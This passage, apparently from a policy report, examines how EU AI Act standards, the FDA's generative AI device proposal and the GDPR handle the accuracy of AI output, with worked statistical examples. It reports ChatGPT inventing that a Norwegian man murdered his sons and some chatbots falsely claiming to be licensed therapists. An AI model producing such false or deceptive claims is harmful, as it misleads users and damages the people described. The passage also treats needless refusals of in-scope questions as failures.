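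There is even less for generated text. Portail Qualité's July list includes a European project on evaluating the accuracy of computer vision, but the projects closest to generated text are international. ISO/IEC 23282 concerns evaluation methods for accurate language processing, and ISO/IEC 25590 covers the quality of generative AI output. Both were still in development. CEN and CENELEC can adopt international standards, but the Commission does not always find them suitable. It rejected one on AI management systems partly because that standard and the Act use "risk" in different senses. For now, no harmonised standard determines whether the answer about Japanese ambulances in the previous section should score 75%, 60% or zero.

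The standards may also have difficulty passing the Commission's review. Its checklist requires tests that others can reproduce and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. Such wording will be hard to write, because a standard that covers every sector has to leave the choice of metric to somebody. When officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, one of the main problems they found was the level of detail in the technical requirements. If the finished standards are inadequate, the Commission can write its own "common specifications", but in February 2026 it had no plans to do so.

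### Who sits on the committee

National standards bodies appoint the experts of JTC 21. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, describes Europe's AI standards bodies as heavily skewed towards the tech industry. Of the 143 members the group identified, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55% (Kroet, 2025, *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*). The group put academics at 16% and civil society at 9% in its questions to the European Commission (2025).

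The Commission gave the Ombudsman different figures, citing a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Different labels may explain part of the discrepancy, since a self-employed consultant could count as a consultancy in one survey and as an independent in the other. Outsiders cannot check this because the committee does not publish its membership, agendas or minutes, and even the Commission holds no official figures on affiliations. The European Ombudsman's letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, describes the transparency of the process as unresolved.

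Some industry presence is necessary, as the Commission argues, because companies employ many of the people who know how to test these systems. Trade unions, consumer groups and small businesses also have seats, and seven Commission officials attend without a vote. Still, a provider benefits from a standard that accepts many metrics, because it can pick the one on which its system does best. No one can tell whether company experts are pushing for such a standard until there is a draft on accuracy to read.

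### A benefits system that declares 97%

Suppose that in 2028 a company sells an AI system to a city's housing benefit office. A caseworker enters a claimant's circumstances, and the system writes a paragraph saying whether the claimant qualifies and why. The company declares an accuracy of 97% in the system's instructions. It tested the system on 2,000 closed cases and counted an answer as right if the verdict matched the office's original decision, which it did in 1,940 cases.

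The figure may be correct and still leave out important information. If 300 of the 2,000 claimants were entitled to the benefit, a program that rejected every claim would have scored 85%. If the system wrongly rejected 48 of those 300 people, it turned away 16% of everyone who was entitled, and those rejections account for most of its 60 errors.

The mix of cases matters as well:

| Type of claimant | Test cases | Correct | Accuracy |
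|---|---|---|---|
| Employees on regular pay | 1,800 | 1,782 | 99% |
| Self-employed people | 200 | 158 | 79% |
| All | 2,000 | 1,940 | 97% |

If 40% of the city's real claimants are self-employed, the accuracy to expect in use is:

0.6 × 99% + 0.4 × 79% = 91%

A market surveillance authority would have several grounds to contest the declaration:

- It could show that the test data do not represent the claimants.
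- It could argue that the metric does not suit the purpose, because it gives wrongful rejections no extra weight and ignores the written explanation. A letter with the right verdict and an invented appeal deadline counts as correct.
- It could attack the answer key, since the office's original decisions include some that an appeal later reversed.
- It could object that the instructions do not mention the 79%.
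- It could run its own test. If it checked 200 recent cases and found 12 errors, it would have good evidence against the declared figure, because a system with a true error rate of 3% would make 12 or more only about 2% of the time.

The authority could not object that 97% is below the legal minimum, because the Act doesn't set one. It would have to argue that the level is inappropriate given the risk and the state of the art, for example by showing that rival systems reach 99% on the same cases. It also could not treat one wrong rejection as a breach of Article 15, since a declared accuracy of 97% implies an error rate of 3%. The rejected claimant can complain to the authority, but to get the money she would have to appeal against the office's decision. The authority could not replace a reasonable metric with one it preferred. If the company had chosen its metric by following a cited harmonised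 standard, the authority would have to show why the result was still inadequate.

A cautious company might declare 90% accuracy instead. It would then be easier to defend the declaration as true, but harder to argue that the level of accuracy is appropriate and harder to sell the system.

### The accuracy paradox

Li, Yi and Chen (2026) argue in *Accuracy paradox* that the whole approach is mistaken because regulators who concentrate on accuracy reward output that looks correct and may worsen the harm from false output. They want rules to address how well an answer is justified, whether it conveys uncertainty, and how it affects the reader's judgement, as well as its accuracy.

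Li and colleagues argue that accuracy only measures agreement with a reference standard, and that such standards favour whatever is easy to find and verify. The faulty answer keys in the previous section support this argument. Li and colleagues also point out that an invented academic reference could pass a check of its separate parts if the authors and journal are real but the article does not exist. That is true, but the claim that the article exists is false and a metric that tests this claim will catch it, so the example is an argument against a badly chosen metric rather than against accuracy duties in general.

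Their most serious argument is that people trust a system more, and check it less, as its accuracy rises. Whether this cancels out the gain depends on the numbers. Take 10,000 answers of which 5% are wrong, and suppose that users check 60% of the answers and spot every error in those they check. They miss 200 errors. If the error rate falls to 3% and users check only 20%, they miss 240, so the more accurate system does more harm. If the error rate falls to 1% and users still check 20%, they miss only 80. The paradox can therefore occur when accuracy improves slightly and checking falls sharply, but it is not a general law. Article 14 of the Act also partly addresses the problem by requiring providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output.

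Li and colleagues are also right that a count of false claims misses output that misleads without being false. But several of their examples of harm, including ChatGPT's invented story that a Norwegian man had murdered his children, come from general chatbots. Article 15 does not apply to these chatbots, so its accuracy rule did not cause those harms.

The case for measurable duties is that an authority can prove a breach. Nearly all the objections to the benefits system above depended on counting something. If the law required only that the system be "trustworthy", the company could answer each objection with its own definition of the word, and the authority would struggle to defend a fine in court. Much of what Li and colleagues want can also be measured. A provider could report how often the system is right when it expresses confidence, how often it omits a benefit the claimant could receive,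 and how many planted errors caseworkers notice.

The objection is therefore strong against a single headline percentage but gives little reason to avoid measuring accuracy. Article 15 refers to "metrics" in the plural, so providers can declare all of these figures, but it does not say how many they must declare. JTC 21 may have to specify the number in the accuracy standard, which it has not yet written.

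## How medical device regulators use clinicians' judgement as the standard

Medical device regulators have long asked manufacturers to prove accuracy with numbers, and they have a settled method for devices that answer yes or no. That method does not suit generated text, because a patient's question can have several good answers. The US regulator, the FDA, is considering a standard based on clinicians' judgement. Clinicians would help to set the marking criteria, mark the answers and provide the level of performance that a device has to match.

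### Testing a device that answers yes or no

Consider software that looks for tumours in scans. Its manufacturer collects scans from 1,000 patients whose true condition doctors have established by biopsy or by following them for several years. Those findings are the reference standard. Suppose 100 of the patients have a tumour, and the software flags 90 of them, along with 45 of the 900 who have none. Then:

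- sensitivity, the share of patients with tumours that it flags, is 90/100 = 90%
- specificity, the share of patients without tumours that it clears, is 855/900 = 95%

The manufacturer fixes the pass mark before the test. With only 100 tumours in the sample, the true sensitivity could plausibly be between about 83% and 94%. The software would therefore pass if the manufacturer had to show a sensitivity above 80%, but fail if the threshold were 85%.

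When no biopsy or other measurement can settle what a scan shows, manufacturers may ask several radiologists to read it and use their majority verdict as the reference standard. Using clinicians' judgement this way is an old practice, but in these studies the radiologists choose from a few fixed answers.

### Why generated text does not fit

A woman with diabetes might tell a chatbot that her morning blood sugar has been high all week and ask what to do about her insulin. A good reply might suggest raising the dose slightly under her clinic's written plan, ask whether she has missed any injections, or tell her to ring the clinic today. Three competent doctors could each choose a different reply. A grader using an answer key with only one of these replies would mark the other two wrong.

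Specificity is even harder to transfer from scans to text. For scans, it depends on counting the healthy patients the software did not flag. The equivalent for text would be counting the false statements a reply could have contained but did not, and there is no limit to those. An evaluator can still calculate specificity for a narrow question, such as whether the reply told the patient to seek emergency care.

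According to MedTech Dive, the FDA thinks the range of an AI device's possible inputs and outputs may be too large to test. A patient can phrase a question in any way and keep talking for an hour, and the same question may get a different reply the next day.

In November 2024, the FDA put these problems to the first meeting of its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts. The minutes, FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), list the topics as testing before sale, risk management and monitoring after sale. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists, members considered hallucination rates important, along with sensitivity and specificity for the device's particular tasks. They also advised the FDA to look at how results vary between patient groups and with a model's "temperature", a setting that controls how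 randomly it chooses words.

### Errors that look right

Measuring a hallucination rate requires a definition of hallucination. In *Hallucinations in medical devices* (2025), five FDA researchers, Granstedt, Kc and colleagues, propose defining it as a plausible error. This excludes errors that the user can easily see and trace to a known fault in the device. They call a hallucination "impactful" if it makes the device perform worse at its task, and "benign" if it has no significant effect. This research proposal does not bind manufacturers.

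Granstedt and colleagues' clearest example is a CT scan, an X-ray image that a computer assembles from many measurements. When a scanner measures from too few angles, streaks appear across the image, but radiologists recognise them and know their cause. When an AI model sharpened a low-resolution scan, it added two loops of bowel and some plaque-like features that the patient did not have. These additions were evident only by comparison with a reference image made from complete data. Granstedt and colleagues class both the streaks and the additions as impactful errors, but only the additions as hallucinations.

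Whether an error is plausible depends on who sees it. If a device tells a patient to take 40 units of insulin instead of 4, she may believe it, but her specialist would probably notice the error at once. The same sentence could therefore be a hallucination in a device for patients but an ordinary error in a device for specialists. The MHRA's wider definition comes from AI Airlock, the UK regulator's supervised testing scheme for AI medical devices. That definition includes nonsensical output that a user would often spot. Hallucination rates measured under the two definitions are therefore not comparable.

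Granstedt and colleagues focus on plausibility because clinicians are the usual safeguard against a device's errors. They warn that an AI model could make fewer harmful errors than older software and still leave patients worse off. Suppose the old software makes 20 harmful errors in 1,000 scans and radiologists catch 90% of them, so 2 get through. If a new model makes 8 but radiologists catch only half of them, 4 get through.

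The definition isn't yet ready for use in a pass-or-fail test. Granstedt and colleagues do not say how plausible an error must be to count, and leave that threshold for others to study. They also acknowledge that a benign hallucination can become harmful later. For example, if a summary puts an old, healed fracture in the wrong leg, it may make no difference until a surgeon relies on the record.

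### The FDA's discussion paper and its risk grid

The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI devices, dated 18 August 2026, is neither guidance nor policy. The FDA states that the paper proposes no policy changes and does not set out what evidence the agency will expect from manufacturers. The paper leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers to adopt the paper's ideas.

The most detailed account is Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), which quotes the FDA paper's main passages. Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies get such devices approved, so it has a commercial interest in the proposals it praises. Since 2024, it has urged the FDA to adopt some of the same ideas.

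The paper begins with a grid for assessing risk. One axis concerns how independently a function acts and has four levels:

- It gives information without directing anyone to act, such as a score for the risk of heart disease.
- It gives information that directs action, such as urging a patient to go to hospital.
- It takes action under a clinician's supervision.
- It acts entirely on its own.

The other axis is the severity of the consequences of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Advice to use hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy ranks low, while advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks high, although both are only information. Among autonomous functions, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. The higher a function ranks, the more evidence the manufacturer would have to supply.

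Under this proposal, the FDA would look at an output's substance rather than its label. Adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction would not make it less directive. A function for patients might rank higher than the same function for doctors, because patients are less able to check the answer. The FDA would also consider how a realistic conversation develops, since a chat that begins with general information can end with advice to change a dose.

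In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the grid but asks for objective criteria and worked examples. The Chamber, whose members include device makers and model developers, fears that manufacturers will base their designs on the boundaries between categories rather than on the risks. This concern is realistic, because "Your reading is above the range in your plan" and "take two more units" could lead a patient to do the same thing, even though the first looks much less directive.

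### The ten benchmarking elements

The FDA modelled the next part of its proposal on how medicine assesses doctors, who sit examinations, practise under supervision and face further checks during their careers. The equivalent of the examination is benchmarking, or testing the device on many cases without involving patients. The manufacturer would have to test the finished product, and results for the underlying model alone would not be enough.

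Innolitics lists ten elements, and the FDA and the manufacturer would choose from them based on the device's use and risk. The failures in the last column are made-up examples.

| Element | What the test examines | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | Whether the device escalates in time, without doing so needlessly | It reassures a man with crushing chest pain |
| Scope | Resistance to manipulation and to drifting off its task, without refusing proper questions | A diabetes device will not explain what insulin does |
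| Uncertainty | Whether its confidence matches the evidence | It presents a disputed screening age as settled |
| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions and special groups of patients | It recommends ibuprofen to someone taking warfarin |
| Gathering information | Follow-up questions and the range of diagnoses considered | It settles on migraine without asking about a head injury |
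| Calculation | Doses, unit conversions and impossible values | It treats a weight in pounds as kilograms |
| Communication | Clarity, empathy and the risk of over-reliance | It explains a dose in terms the patient cannot follow |
| Reliability | Repeated runs, rewording and long conversations | It changes the dose when the patient rephrases the question |
| Groups of patients | Results by demographic group, dialect, accent and literacy | It misunderstands patients with a regional accent |
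| Independent action | Planning, handling of software faults and human approval before irreversible steps | It sends a prescription without the required approval |

This definition of error covers much more than false statements. The device that settled on migraine may have written nothing untrue about migraine, but it failed because a competent clinician would have asked another question first. An evaluator who checked each claim in its reply against a textbook would miss the problem.

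### When caution counts as a failure

A device cannot pass these tests just by being cautious. Sending a patient to hospital needlessly counts as a failure, and so does refusing a question within the device's scope. The Chamber also asks the FDA to weigh the harm from both needless referrals and missed emergencies.

Suppose 1,000 people consult a chatbot about their symptoms, and 50 of them need emergency care. A manufacturer could choose between three versions:

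| Version | Emergencies missed | Needless referrals |
|---|---|---|
| Refers everyone | 0 | 950 |
| Cautious | 2 | 95 |
| Relaxed | 5 | 19 |

The best version depends on how many needless referrals are as bad as one missed emergency. If the number is 25 or fewer, the relaxed version does the least harm. From 26 to 427, the cautious version does, and from 428 upwards, the version that refers everyone does. Clinicians can help to estimate the harm from needless referrals and missed emergencies, but no medical fact determines that number, and patients, hospitals and insurers may well disagree about it.

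The paper also treats false confidence about contested or outdated information as a safety failure, which complicates the use of clinicians as an answer key. Suppose five clinicians vote three to two that a healthy patient should have a certain scan. Explaining why doctors disagree would be more accurate than replying "you should have the scan", but a device that did so would get no credit unless the key recorded the split as well as the majority's verdict.

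Kalai and colleagues found that ordinary model tests reward guessing. These rules would reduce that reward, since a confident guess could count against the device. Declining to answer a question that the device should be able to handle could also count against it.

### Five ways to confirm the results with clinical evidence

Good results in benchmarking may not carry over to real care, so the FDA suggests five further kinds of evidence, in rising order of rigour and patient exposure:

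1. In a retrospective evaluation, the manufacturer runs the device on the records of past patients, with some synthetic cases if real ones are scarce.
2. In a shadow deployment, the device runs alongside real care but clinicians do not see its output.
3. Trained actors play patients and talk to the device.
4. Clinicians judge real cases, in some studies without knowing which answers came from the device.
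5. A prospective study follows patients while the device is in use, sometimes with a randomised comparison group.

The FDA says not every device would need a prospective study. But for conversational devices, the cheaper methods don't fully show how patients would respond. Old records contain only the answers to questions a doctor asked, so if the device would have asked something else, nobody knows what the patient would have replied. An actor can answer a new question, but only from a script or by improvising. Shadow deployment cannot show whether a patient would have understood and followed the advice. The Chamber wants the FDA to give examples of when shadow deployment would be enough.

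A prospective study can also use patient outcomes as the standard instead of clinicians' opinions. Clinicians may disagree about the best reply to the woman with high blood sugar, but a trial can measure whether patients who use the device have better blood sugar after six months. Trials are a poor way to find rare errors, though, because a trial with a few hundred patients may not contain any.

### Who marks the answers

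Under the FDA's proposal, manufacturers would set the test method and acceptance criteria in advance. The marking scheme would follow clinical guidelines or have expert approval. Adjudicators would be independent of both the company submitting the device and the developer of the model inside it.

The FDA adds that its expectations of independence "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM" (large language model). This extends the independence requirement to AI judges but does not commit the FDA to accepting their verdicts. Innolitics, however, takes it as conditional permission to use AI judges, and adds that the manufacturer must check the judge against a sample marked by humans, which is a sensible precaution.

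A judge's independence from a company also doesn't guarantee that its errors are independent. Hossain and colleagues found that models from different companies share many errors. If a device runs on one developer's model, an AI judge from a rival developer would seem to meet the requirement, but it could approve exactly the errors the device is most likely to make.

Manufacturers are interested in AI judges because proving that an error is rare takes so many cases. Suppose a manufacturer wants to show, with 95% confidence, that its device gives dangerous advice in fewer than 1 in 1,000 replies. Even if the test finds no dangerous replies at all, the number of replies *n* must satisfy:

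0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ 2,995

If three clinicians each spent ten minutes on every reply, they would need about 1,500 hours in total. Innolitics proposes that humans mark 1,000 of 10,000 reports and that an AI judge trained on their work mark the rest.

This works better for common errors than for rare ones. If 1 report in 1,000 contains a dangerous error, the human-marked sample has a 37% chance of containing none. The manufacturer would then have no evidence that the judge can recognise such an error. The manufacturer could test the judge by planting known errors in the sample, but they would have to be as plausible as real ones.

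### A panel's consensus or a median clinician

For questions with no single correct answer, the FDA suggests two possible comparators. One is a group of qualified clinicians who agree on what good care requires. The other is "a median clinician in practice", meaning one who performs better than half of clinicians and worse than the other half.

Whether a device is compared with the median clinician or with the majority decision of a panel can determine whether it passes. Suppose five clinicians give unsafe advice in 2%, 4%, 6%, 10% and 18% of cases, so the median error rate is 6%. If their errors were independent and each case had one safe and one unsafe option, a majority would choose the unsafe option in only about 0.3% of cases. A device with a 5% error rate would do better than the median clinician but much worse than the panel.

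Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) describes the second option as a comparison with average clinicians, but the mean differs from the median. In this example, one clinician's high error rate raises the mean to 8%, so a device with a 7% error rate would do better than the mean but worse than the median.

The median also depends on which clinicians are in the group. A median diabetes specialist probably adjusts insulin better than a median family doctor. Some patients would otherwise get no advice, and for them a device could be better than no doctor but still worse than a good one. When FDA advisers discussed therapy chatbots, one speaker said the question was "compared to what", according to RAPS. In the same discussion, the psychiatrist John Torous wanted to assume the worst outcomes and have each chatbot prove that it avoids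 them.

Using the median clinician as the standard still requires a panel to mark the clinicians' answers and the device's, but it would treat a very accurate device more fairly in one respect. If the panel's own answers serve as the answer key, even a perfect system loses marks whenever the panel is wrong, as in the earlier example of three experts. But adjudicators who mark both sets of answers without knowing whose is whose make mistakes that affect both sides, so the device can still score higher than the clinicians.

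### Where the pass mark comes from

Manufacturers would have to set acceptance criteria before the test, but Innolitics's paper doesn't describe how to derive them, and criteria set in advance can still be bad. The manufacturer of the symptom chatbot could decide that one missed emergency is as bad as 20 needless referrals, or as bad as 400, and each choice would lead to a different product.

A manufacturer could derive the pass mark for its device in several ways. It could measure how clinicians perform on the same cases and require the device to match them, but it would have to pay for a second study. It could adopt the results of a similar device already on the market, if there is one. Or it could ask patients and clinicians how they weigh the different harms, and calculate the pass mark from their answers. The FDA acknowledges that the usual statistical methods for showing effectiveness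 may not suit studies of open-ended output, and asks how to set sample sizes for these studies.

In the FDA's defence, Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the agency's paper is only meant to gather feedback. A single pass mark for both poison ivy and stroke would also make no sense. Future guidance could still set a procedure, for example by asking each manufacturer to state how many errors of one kind it would accept to avoid one of the other, and whom it consulted. Like Article 15 of the EU AI Act, the FDA's proposal leaves the first choice of threshold to the company.

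The comment period closed on 19 October 2026 and drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The Chamber dislikes the idea of general "competency" and wants the FDA to assess the specific tasks a device performs, such as gathering information or recognising when to escalate. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers to be responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate their own tools. That argument concerns who should pay for the tests and answer for them, and is compatible with having independent people mark the results.

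Some lawyers doubt that the FDA has authority over devices that can do a doctor's work, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, told MedTech Dive that the feedback will inform future guidance. On 3 November, Reuter (2026) wrote in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the FDA still planned to develop a policy.

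### Errors found after sale

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The manufacturer could repeat the benchmarks at intervals, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for gradual changes in performance. The FDA asks whether AI systems could do some of this monitoring.

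Monitoring matters more for these devices than for the tumour software because the company that sells the device may not control the model inside it. If the developer updates the model, the device's answers may change. The FDA suggests that developers could voluntarily file confidential information about their models, including promises to notify device makers of updates. The agency could consult this file when reviewing a device, but the device maker would still have to prove that its own product works.

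Innolitics strongly favours less testing before sale in exchange for more monitoring afterwards, because testing before sale can bankrupt a small company. As it says, real use will reveal failures that no test anticipated. But the first patients would bear more of the risk, and manufacturers would have to look for errors in a device that is already earning them money. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomes the focus on monitoring but told MedTech Dive that, in her experience, vendors do not always keep their products working well.

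### Whether the FDA has already cleared a generative device

Reports conflict on whether any generative AI device has passed FDA review. The department's spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that was "generative AI-enabled". But Innolitics reports that the FDA cleared a product from UpDoc (K253281) on 23 December 2025, and describes it as a supervised function that uses a language model. UpDoc (2026) announced the clearance the following June.

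The most likely explanation is a difference in classification. According to Innolitics, the product has "conversation on the outside and a deterministic protocol on the inside", meaning that the language model talks to the patient while fixed rules determine the medical decision. The spokesperson's statement is correct if it covers only devices whose medical output comes from a generative model. It is too broad under the discussion paper's definition, which covers any model that generates synthetic content, including text and audio (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

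UpDoc's clearance therefore does not show that the FDA has accepted free-form medical advice. It came through the 510(k) route, which requires a manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A fixed protocol also makes decisions easier to mark than open-ended answers, because an evaluator can check each one against the protocol. The conversation can still introduce errors. If a patient says her blood sugar is 115 and the model records 150, the decision will follow the protocol but be based on the wrong number.

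Other generative products have some form of FDA recognition but are not authorised. The FDA has granted "breakthrough" status, which speeds up development and review, to tools that draft radiology reports from chest X-rays. Its TEMPO pilot exempts companies from the usual authorisation before sale while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice.

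### Health chatbots outside the rules

Most people who ask an AI system about their health use a general chatbot, which the FDA does not currently regulate. The FDA says it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices" (quoted by Innolitics). American law defines a device largely by its intended use, such as diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The main evidence of intended use is the manufacturer's claims in labelling and advertising.

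A company that sells a model as a general assistant stays outside the device rules, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms. If another company sells the same model as a tool for adjusting insulin, that product is a device, and the company has to satisfy the FDA before selling it, although both products could give a patient the same wrong dose.

Some products with a clear connection to health also escape review. In 2024 Dexcom gave its over-the-counter glucose sensors a generative AI feature that analyses users' data and makes personal wellness recommendations. Dexcom said the feature did not need FDA review before release. Congress has also excluded certain software that supports health professionals from review. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* lists as one condition that the professional can independently review the basis for a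 recommendation. A chatbot that advises patients cannot rely on this exclusion, so its status depends on whether its purpose is medical.

The discussion paper does not settle borderline cases, and Covington (2026) points out that it does not answer many developers' first question, which is whether their product is a device at all. One lawyer told MedTech Dive that most companies are keeping to uses that do not trigger device rules, such as administrative work, until the FDA clarifies what it will require.

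The intended-use test is practical because if every tool that people consult about their health were a device, the FDA would have to review search engines and general chatbots along with insulin software. But the test takes little account of how people actually use a product. At the FDA's 2025 advisory meeting, the researcher William Agnew cited a study in which nearly a quarter of language model users had used one for mental health. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health.

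Agnew also said that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. A company's terms may say that its chatbot gives no medical advice, while the chatbot tells a user that it is a licensed professional. If regulators count only the company's own words as evidence of intended use, the product stays outside the device rules despite the false claim. If they also count the chatbot's words, a single hallucination could be evidence that the company is selling an unauthorised device.

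## How data protection law handles false statements about people

The GDPR covers general chatbots that fall outside the rules for medical devices and high-risk AI systems, but a product's purpose still affects how accurate its information about people must be.

### The accuracy principle

Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The controller must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay, but it doesn't have to achieve perfect results. Under Article 5(2), it must also be able to show that it complies.

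People, but not companies, can enforce the accuracy principle themselves. Article 16 lets them have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed. Article 17 lets them have data erased on certain grounds, such as unlawful processing, with an exception for freedom of expression and information. Article 18 lets them demand that the controller stop using the data for most purposes while it checks a disputed statement.

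In *Nowak* (2017), the EU Court of Justice showed how the purpose of data affects whether it is accurate. The case concerned a trainee accountant who wanted to see his exam script. The Court held that his answers were personal data, but that he could not use the right to rectification to correct the wrong ones. An exam script is meant to record what the candidate knew on the day, and a wrong answer does that accurately. The data would be inaccurate if the examiners had mixed up two scripts and credited him with somebody else's answers.

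### Whether a generated sentence is a record of fact

AI companies can make a similar argument about chatbots. A language model does not look people up in a file, and OpenAI warns in its terms that the model may produce "Output that does not accurately reflect real people, places, or facts" (quoted by the privacy group noyb, 2025). If the purpose is to generate plausible text, and users know this, a false sentence about someone is no more a faulty record than a wrong exam answer is.

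The comparison with exam scripts is weak because people read the two kinds of text for different purposes. An examiner reads a script as evidence of what the candidate knows, but someone who asks a chatbot who a person is wants information about that person. noyb treats OpenAI's warning as an admission that the model cannot comply with Article 5(1)(d).

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, set up a taskforce on ChatGPT that reported in May 2024. According to the law firm William Fry, the taskforce accepted that the purpose of the processing was to train the model rather than to provide accurate information. But ThePrint reported that the taskforce also found users were likely to take the output as factually accurate. It concluded that warnings help to prevent misunderstanding but are "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle",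 as quoted in Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024). The law firm Ashurst says the authorities also want technical measures that prevent or correct inaccurate output.

The taskforce's argument would have been stronger if it had separated training from answering. A model can learn grammar as well from a false newspaper article as from a true one, so the false article may be accurate enough for training. Answering a question about a named person uses data for a different purpose. The taskforce's report set out a "common denominator" among national authorities whose own investigations were still under way, and was not a ruling on OpenAI.

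The UK's ICO puts more weight on the purpose of the application. In its 2024 consultation on generative AI, it said that a tool for helping games designers invent storylines need not be accurate, even if it gives real people fictional roles. A tool that people use as a source of information needs to be much more accurate, and its developer must tell business customers and users how reliable it is. In practice, the two positions are close for a chatbot that answers questions about people. They differ more for a chatbot sold as entertainment, where the ICO relies more on clear labelling.

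Sweden's data protection authority has since issued more technical guidance. Li and colleagues report that this 2025 guidance treats the accuracy principle as a practical tool against hallucinations and recommends measures such as giving the model documents to draw on, setting confidence thresholds and having people review the output.

Privacy lawyers have also asked whether an invented statement about a real person is personal data at all. *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, which Jansen wrote with Per Meyerdierks in October 2026, suggests that this depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual. That test gives sensible results in clear cases. If a user requests a comic story in which a neighbour robs a bank, nobody learns anything about the neighbour. But if the user asks "Who is my neighbour?" and the answer mentions a bank robbery, it looks like information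 about the neighbour. A statement does not fall outside the GDPR just because it is false, since the right to rectification would otherwise have nothing to correct.

### How a complaint proceeds

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen from Trondheim, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to kill the third, and was serving Norway's maximum sentence of 21 years. Nobody had ever accused him of a crime. But he does have three sons, the answer named his home town correctly, and the age gap between the two boys in the story was close to the real one. noyb complained on his behalf on 20 March 2025, alleging a breach of Article 5(1)(d). A complaint like his goes through up to four stages:

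1. **The person objects.** Holmen contacted OpenAI about the false output. The GDPR prescribes no form for this, but the person should identify the false statement and explain what is wrong with it.
2. **The controller responds.** It has one month, or up to three for complex requests. If it refuses, it must give reasons and mention the right to complain to an authority. According to noyb, OpenAI sent Holmen a "template-answer" that did not deal with his case.
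3. **A data protection authority decides.** A person can complain to the authority at home, but if the company has its main EU establishment in another country, the authority there normally leads. It can order correction or erasure, restrict the processing, and impose a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.
4. **A court reviews the decision.** Either side can challenge it, and the Court of Justice held in 2023 that national courts must review such decisions in full, including the facts. The person can also sue an authority that gives no news of the complaint for three months.

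The person may also skip the authority and sue the company directly, including for damages. Holmen instead complained to the Norwegian authority, Datatilsynet, asking it to make OpenAI delete the output and fine-tune the model (train it further on selected examples) until it produced accurate results about him. He also suggested a fine.

### What evidence the person must bring

The leading judgment on evidence is *TU and RE v Google* (C-460/20), which the Court of Justice decided in December 2022. Two managers of a group of investment companies asked Google to remove articles criticising the group from search results for their names, saying the articles contained false claims. Google refused because it could not tell whether the claims were true. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the Court of Justice whether people in this position must first obtain a court decision against the publisher.

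The Court held that they need not. They must show that the information is manifestly inaccurate, or that a part of it is which is not minor in relation to the whole. But they only have to provide evidence that they can reasonably be expected to find. The search engine does not have to investigate the facts itself, and its duty depends on what it receives:

| What the search engine receives | What it must do |
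|---|---|
| Relevant and sufficient evidence of manifest inaccuracy | Remove the link from searches for the name |
| A court decision against the publisher that finds the information inaccurate | Remove the link from searches for the name |
| Evidence that leaves the matter unclear | Nothing yet; the person can go to an authority or court |
| Notice of legal proceedings about the alleged inaccuracy | Add a warning about the proceedings to the search results |

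Holmen's case would be easy under this test. An extract from the population register could show that his sons were alive, and a police certificate could show that he had no convictions. Once OpenAI had these documents, it could hardly call the matter unclear. A vaguer accusation would be much harder to disprove. If a chatbot wrote that a manager had bullied staff at a former company, no register would disprove it, and colleagues might disagree about whether it happened.

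The Court has not yet applied the test to a chatbot, and there are reasons to make it easier for the person to meet in that case. The Google ruling protects articles that others wrote and that the public may have a right to read. The publisher may have evidence for them that Google has never seen. An invented biography has no such publisher, and the company whose model generated it may have no source at all. It would be odd to let the company keep producing the bullying claim just because the manager could not disprove it.

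The evidence requirement also applies beyond search engines. In *Deldits* (C-247/23), decided in March 2025, a refugee asked Hungary's asylum authority to correct his gender in its register. The Court again let the authority ask for relevant and sufficient evidence that the person could reasonably provide, but not for proof of surgery.

### The complaints that went to Ireland

noyb's first complaint against OpenAI concerned a much smaller error. It filed the complaint in Austria on 29 April 2024 for an unnamed public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT got wrong. Meyer (2024), in *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI’s ‘hallucinations’*, confirmed that this was Max Schrems, the founder of noyb. The complaint also concerned access to the data that OpenAI held about him. In noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), the group quoted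 OpenAI's position that factual accuracy in large language models "remains an area of active research".

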